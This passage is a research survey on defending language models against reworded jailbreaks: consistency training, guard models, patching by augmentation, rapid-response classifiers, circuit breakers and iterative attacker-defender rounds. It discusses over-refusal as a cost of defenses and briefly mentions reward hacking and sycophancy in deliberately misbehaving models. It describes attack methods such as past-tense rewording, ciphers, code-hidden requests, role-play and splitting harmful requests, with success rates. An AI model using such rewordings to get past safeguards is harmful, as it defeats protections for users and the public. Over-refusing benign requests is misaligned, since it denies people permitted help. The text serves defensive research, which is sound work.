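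All three methods also need a plain version that the model handles correctly. If the model answers a harmful request in plain wording, consistency training can teach it to answer the other wordings too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding requests that the model did not refuse at first. Africa and Mani showed that the danger is real by testing seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but each one reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes bad behavior that is easily disturbed and strengthens bad behavior that is stable.

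When consistency training covers grammatical form, the result depends heavily on which form's answers the model learns to copy. Commands suit harmful requests, which Gemma-2 2B handled best in that form in Klerings and colleagues' test. But the model also refused about three times as many borderline benign commands as conditionals, and training it to treat every form like a command would spread that over-refusal. A developer could avoid this by having the model copy its answers to commands for harmful requests, and its answers to the form it refuses least for harmless ones. Someone would then have to label the requests as harmful or harmless, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

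Identical answers can also be wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details may learn to ignore relevant ones too. If it learns to ignore tense, it may miss whether the user is asking about history or wants instructions.

Consistency training replaces the written refusals, but someone still has to choose the rewordings, and a model that has learned to treat past-tense questions like commands may still treat conditionals differently. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same pairs of commands and past-tense questions, one with OPCT and the other on fixed refusals. If OPCT reduces memorization, the copy trained with OPCT should refuse more harmful conditionals than the other copy, without refusing more harmless ones.

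### Guard models

Many systems also use a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's answers and can block them. The tense of the request should not affect a guard that judges only the answer, but the wording of the answer may. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. If a model answers a past-tense question with an account of what people used to do, a guard with this weakness could miss harmful content that it would catch in a list of instructions.

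They apply consistency training to the guard itself. A language model paraphrases an answer several times and discards paraphrases that it judges to have changed the meaning. The guard then scores all n versions, and training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat{p}\rvert$$

where p_i is the safety score of version i and p̂ is a common target computed from all the scores. The obvious target is their average, but that pushed scores upward, so the guards became consistent partly by calling more answers safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target according to how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, close to the lower group. If a few scored much lower, it was the 75th, and otherwise it was the 40th, slightly below the middle.

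The table shows results for the larger version of each guard. A flip means at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on an answer. Accuracy is agreement with human safety labels on BeaverTails, a separate test set.

| Guard model | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
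| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |

The flip rates overstate how often the guards change their verdicts overall, because each rate is a simple average over three groups of answers, regardless of group size: those the guard first rated clearly unsafe, uncertain and clearly safe. Before training, all three guards changed their verdict on fewer than 1% of the clearly safe answers. The ShieldGemma row also shows that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since its flip rate fell by nearly half but it still disagreed with the human labels about half the time.

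Pinneri and Louizos then tested six guards on styles absent from the training, including legal language and imitation Shakespeare. All six changed fewer of their clearly unsafe verdicts than before the training. On clearly safe answers, three became more consistent and three less so. Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on 27% of these answers, up from 19%, which would mean blocking more harmless answers because of their style.

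The training data may be part of the problem. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were close in meaning by human ratings. That share reached about 92% only with a cutoff so strict that the model missed nearly all the real matches. A guard trained on poor paraphrases learns to give the same score to answers that differ in meaning, and some of those differences may affect safety. The experiments also used only natural paraphrases and did not test the guards against an attacker who keeps rewording a request until a harmful answer gets through.

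## Adding defenses one rewording at a time

A common objection to augmentation is that each patch stops one rewording and attackers switch to another. The objection is strongest if there are too many rewordings to cover, if every patch makes the model refuse more harmless requests, and if attackers find new rewordings faster than developers can patch them.

### How many rewordings there are

The eight forms that Klerings and colleagues tested cover only some of the possible combinations of mood, tense and voice. Questions, statements and conditionals can each take three tenses and two voices, which makes 18 forms, and the plain command brings the total to 19. If an attacker can also choose among ten languages and four framings, such as a story or a role-play, one request has 19 × 10 × 4 = 760 versions, even without changes to its vocabulary.

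In general, if the first feature of a request has m₁ options, the second m₂, and so on up to feature k, the numbers of combinations and of separate options are

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}m_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{k}m_i$$

In the example these come to 760 and 33. Developers who had to patch every combination would never finish, but 33 patches would be enough if they also worked in combination. The objection depends partly on whether a model trained to refuse past-tense questions in English and commands in French will also refuse past-tense questions in French. Refusal researchers do not seem to have tested this directly. In the earlier image experiments, a network trained against two attacks lost ten points of accuracy when the attacker mixed weaker versions of both, so the two defenses worked together, though imperfectly.

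### What each patch costs

The 2024 past-tense experiment shows how a single patch can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the refusal examples fixed and varied the number of standard conversations in the training data.

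| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense ASR | Borderline benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack success rate reached zero only when the model refused at least 22% of borderline benign requests. The mildest mixture doubled over-refusal and still let about a quarter of the attacks through. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this trade-off, and matched harmless examples might also help. But a developer who repeated this training for every new rewording could soon have a model that refuses most sensitive questions.

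Developers can slow the rise in over-refusal by adding standard conversations along with each patch. Eight patches of 394 refusals each total 3,152, and keeping those at 2% of the data would take about 158,000 examples in total. A large company could manage that, but the number of examples needed grows with every patch.

Developers can instead keep the number of refusals fixed and divide them among more forms. Klerings and colleagues did this by rewording the refusal examples that made up 1% of their training data. Compared with training on refusals of commands alone, this lowered the ASR over ten attempts from 85% to 8% for conditionals and from 58% to 10% for past-tense questions, but raised it from 0% to 23% for commands. They suggest that the ASR for commands rose because the model had fewer refusals of commands to learn from, while most of its ordinary training examples were still commands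 that it should follow.

The model was much safer overall, even though the patch for the new forms made it vulnerable to the old one again. The average ASR over the eight forms fell from 41% to about 12%, and an attacker who knew which form the model resisted least would have succeeded 23% of the time instead of 85%.

### Attackers change methods

A developer can fix a known attack and still leave a model vulnerable to reworded requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared past-tense requests with an older attack that appends optimized strings of characters to a request. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, both attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On its successor, GPT-4o, the strings succeeded 1% of the time and past-tense requests 65%.

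They conclude that newer models can be patched against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The comparison fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The strings came from JailbreakBench, whose creators had optimized them on a different model, Vicuna, so they may have transferred less well to GPT-4o. Only OpenAI knows whether it trained GPT-4o to resist them.

### Rapid response

The best case for patching is that developers may be able to make each new attack useless soon after it appears, even though attackers will keep finding more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of attack, including ciphers, requests hidden in computer code, and conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. They assumed that a developer can recognize harmful answers only after the model has given them, too late to block them.

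The defense starts with one successful example of each attack. A language model summarizes how the example works and then writes similar attacks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. The developer uses the results and an equal number of harmless prompts to fine-tune an input classifier, a separate model that reads each request and can block it. This is also augmentation, but the examples train a classifier instead of the model that answers.

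With one example of each attack, this reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds, averaged over three models. On altered versions the defender had not seen, such as a cipher attack with a different code, it reduced the rate by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% in an altered one.

With only the original examples, repeated to fill the training set, the average ASR over familiar and altered attacks was 12%. Adding generated examples, with 1,000 generation attempts per attack, lowered it to about 1.3%. A competing defense that used a language model to write text-matching rules also stopped most familiar attacks after one example, but it did much worse on altered ones, presumably because the rules stayed closer to the exact text.

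Peng and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of harmless requests as minimal. They measured it on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, after filtering out inappropriate content. They had also used WildChat prompts to train the classifier, which they acknowledge probably helped it on the test. The result suggests that ordinary users would notice little change, but it provides almost no evidence about borderline benign requests, which augmentation is more likely to affect.

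Changes of tense may also be harder for a classifier to catch than these six attacks. People rarely write innocent questions in a cipher or hide them in a half-finished program, so a classifier can block unusual formats without blocking many innocent questions. But many people ask innocent questions about the past, so a classifier trained on past-tense attacks has to separate harmful questions from harmless ones by their content. Generating thousands more harmful examples will not help much unless the harmless examples closely resemble them.

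Rapid response also needs someone to notice the first attack. Peng and colleagues point out that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, or in which each failure does little damage. If a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, a patch the next day would be too late. They also warn that attackers who know how the system generates its examples might be able to design attacks that evade it.

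### Updating a classifier or the model

A developer can retrain a small classifier much more often than a large model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest attacks because retraining is slow and expensive. Updating a classifier also does not change the main model's weights, so it cannot make the model worse at mathematics or writing, and the developer can undo the update if it goes wrong.

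The classifier also lets developers limit mistaken refusals directly, by choosing the score above which it blocks a request. Peng and colleagues set this threshold after training so that the system refused about as many requests in the training data as before. Refusal training has no equally simple control, because the rate of mistaken refusals depends on the whole mixture of training data. However, raising the threshold lets more attacks through, and having a harmless question blocked by a classifier is no better for the user than having the model refuse it.

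Piet and colleagues tested how quickly a classifier goes out of date. They collected 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones covering ten months of 2023, and trained a classifier on the first month. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on the new prompts, using its own predictions as labels. At a threshold that blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of attacks, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never updated. Retraining on human labels did no better.

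These are impressive results for a method that needs so few resources, but the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks came from 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled repeatedly according to popularity and paired with different harmful requests. The classifier could therefore learn a template while it was still rare and recognize it later. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the classifier. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, a service that receives a million of them a day would block 1,000.

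The method also depends on the first training set. When that set covered one week instead of one month, the classifier's own labels no longer worked as well as human ones. At a threshold that blocked 0.3% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 97.3% of attacks when trained on its own labels and 99.8% when trained on human labels. A classifier that misses a new attack labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label.

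Another approach updates the defense during an attack. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, put a small model in front of the main one to rewrite each prompt. Whenever the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriting model so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. The researchers did not update the main model itself because of the cost and the risk that it might lose other abilities.

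In a test on Llama 3, an attack that revises its request after each refusal succeeded 98% of the time without a defense and 61% of the time against a fixed rewriting model. Letting the rewriting model keep learning during the attack cut the success rate by about half, to 31%.

It is less clear whether this method makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The main model became slightly better at predicting good answers to harmless questions, but Kaneko and colleagues did not report how often it refused them. Because the method counts every refusal as evidence of harm, one mistaken refusal could make another more likely. The system rehearses harmless examples from its original training, which should limit this problem, but only a test on borderline benign requests would show whether it does.

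### Defenses that do not list wordings

Some defenses try to make harmful answers less likely whatever the wording. One is "deep alignment", the training mentioned earlier in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. In Klerings and colleagues' test, it narrowed the largest gap between commands and another form by only six percentage points. With 100 requests per form, a change that small could be mostly chance. The training gives the model more opportunities to refuse, but refusal still depends on some signal, and phrasing the request as a conditional may keep that signal weak throughout the answer.

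Circuit-breaker training redirects the pattern of activations associated with harmful content, so that the model produces incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. If the pattern were the same for every wording of a request, this would protect against all of them.

Klerings and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. Harmful requests phrased as commands reliably triggered the circuit breakers' redirection, but those phrased in other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. Both models also refused more of JailbreakBench's borderline benign requests. The original work on circuit breakers had measured over-refusal on WildChat, where such an increase is harder to see.

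Klerings and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers do not solve the problem of grammatical form. Their description supports a narrower claim, because an ordinary refusal is still a safe answer and they give no attack success rates for these models. Other evidence suggests that circuit breakers hold up fairly well against the past tense. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, found that Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers gave harmful answers to only 2% of 100 past-tense questions. Plain Llama-3 8B was already the most resistant model in the 2024 experiment, so the circuit breakers may not explain all of this resistance. They also have weaknesses, since the model with circuit breakers failed on 68.5% of requests disguised as code.

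### Checking answers instead of requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that rejecting harmful answers is easier than guarding against every request that could lead to one. Hundreds of rewordings of a request for the same dangerous instructions should produce similar answers, so a filter on answers has less variety to handle. Filters on requests can miss rewordings, just as refusal training can. The separate input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense.

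Piet and colleagues provide some evidence for finding attacks by starting from the answer. Their second system looks for prompts that have produced a harmful answer. It uses a language model to separate the attack text from the harmful request, then combines the attack text with ten other harmful requests. If the new answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports the prompt as an attack.

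At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this system caught 95.9% of the successful attacks in their collection, so it was less accurate than the updated classifier on familiar methods. They then tried two automated attacks that were absent from the collection:

| New attack | Caught by the updated classifier | Caught by the answer-based system |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

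The percentages cover attacks that produced a harmful answer. The answer-based system did far better on unfamiliar methods, where patching is weakest. It could also supply examples for rapid response, since it finds new attacks without having been shown similar ones.

This system would probably miss changes of tense, because it works by moving a reusable piece of text from one request to another, and a past-tense question contains no such piece. A simpler check that only judges whether the answer is harmful would not have this problem, although the guard models described earlier were sensitive to the style of the answers they judged.

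Checking answers also has practical drawbacks. Peng and colleagues chose an input classifier partly because it adds little delay and lets users see the answer as the model writes it. A service that checks complete answers must delay showing them, and one that checks while the model is writing may show some harmful content before it stops. Some answers are also hard to judge on their own. In the second round of Wang and colleagues' experiment, the attacking model learned to split a harmful request into several technical questions, each of which might have an innocent answer.

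### Teaching refusal earlier

Klerings and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a perfectly balanced set of refusals, because any dataset contains some accidental pattern. They suggest teaching refusal earlier, during pretraining, when the model learns from a huge variety of text. A model trained then on harmful requests in every tense and mood might connect refusal with their meaning. They cite proposals to build human preferences into pretraining and to teach a model the principles behind its behavior before fine-tuning, but do not test either against changes of grammatical form.

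Earlier training would also make mistakes harder to correct. A developer can replace a classifier in a day, but changing pretraining means starting again or training for much longer. Earlier training therefore makes more sense as a way to reduce the number of patches than as a replacement for them.

They also suggest restricting which internal signals can cause a refusal, so that refusals depend on harm rather than grammar. They acknowledge that this is difficult because nobody knows all the irrelevant signals a model uses. A developer who removed them one at a time would face the whack-a-mole problem again inside the network.

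### How to tell whether patching converges

To test the objection, developers can measure how often each newly found rewording succeeds before anyone patches it. Blocking a rewording that has just been patched is weak evidence against the objection, because patches usually work on the rewordings they target. If patching converges, the success rate of new rewordings should fall from round to round while over-refusal stays about the same. If the objection is right, new rewordings should keep succeeding about as often as the old ones did, or their success should fall only as the model refuses more harmless requests.

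Suppose each patch also stops a fraction c of the successful attacks that use the next rewording. If a₁ is the ASR of the first rewording, the ASR of the one found in round t is

$$a_t=a_1(1-c)^{t-1}$$

If the first rewording succeeds 60% of the time and c is one-third, the sixth will succeed 8% of the time. If c is only 6%, the sixth will still succeed 44% of the time. These values of c match the transfer calculated earlier from commands to past-tense questions and to conditionals. Real patches would not all transfer equally well, and attackers would look for the forms with the least transfer, so one-third is probably optimistic.

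Over-refusal could grow during the same rounds. If each patch added three percentage points, the smallest increase in the 2024 experiment, five patches would raise the refusal rate for borderline benign requests from 3% to 18%. A falling ASR would then be poor evidence that patching is worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues come closest to running this test. They used a reasoning model as the attacker and gave it strategies from ten research papers, including the past-tense paper. It attacked Llama-3 8B defended by circuit breakers, analyzed its failures and trained on its successes. The Llama model then trained on the successful attacks, each paired with a refusal, and the cycle repeated. The table shows the attacker's success on 100 harmful requests that neither model had trained on, with eight attempts at each.

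| Stage | ASR |
|---|---|
| Trained attacker against the original model | 73% |
| Same attacker after the first patch | 4% |
| Retrained attacker against the patched model | 9% |
| Retrained attacker after the second patch | 7% |

The attacker's newly found methods worked 73% of the time in the first round and 9% in the second, as expected if the process is converging. The attacker had not become weaker in general, since its success rate against another robust version of Llama-3 8B, which received no patches, rose from 57% to 60% over the same period. This is good evidence that varied patches can protect against attacks outside the training data.

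However, two rounds are too few to show where the process ends. The fall from 9% to 7% after the second patch could easily be chance, so the ASR may already have leveled off. The attacker did switch to other wordings, as the objection predicts, but they worked much less often. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common successful methods in the first round, at about a quarter of successes, but dropped below 5% in the second. Neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions then made up almost half.

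Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that was absent from the training, and its ASR fell from 100% to 96% and then to 38%. The measurement is doubtful, because a rule-based judge scored all of these attacks on the original model as successes, while a language-model judge scored most of them as failures. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in the style of the model's answers rather than slow transfer to an unfamiliar method.

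The researchers included XSTest, the usual test for over-refusal, in the training data, so the experiment cannot show whether over-refusal stayed stable. Average scores on general tasks barely changed, although accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75% to 68%. To limit forgetting, the researchers restarted from the original model each round and trained it on the accumulated attacks. They warn that more rounds could still cause forgetting.

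A stronger test would run for at least five or six rounds and give the attacker the same computing time in each. Researchers would measure over-refusal with borderline benign requests kept out of training and phrased in each newly found form, because training the model to refuse harmful conditionals may cause mistaken refusals only of benign conditionals. They would also test the model against a second attacker that had played no part in the earlier rounds. If only the first attacker's success rate fell, the model would have learned to resist that attacker's methods, and an attacker with different methods could still succeed.
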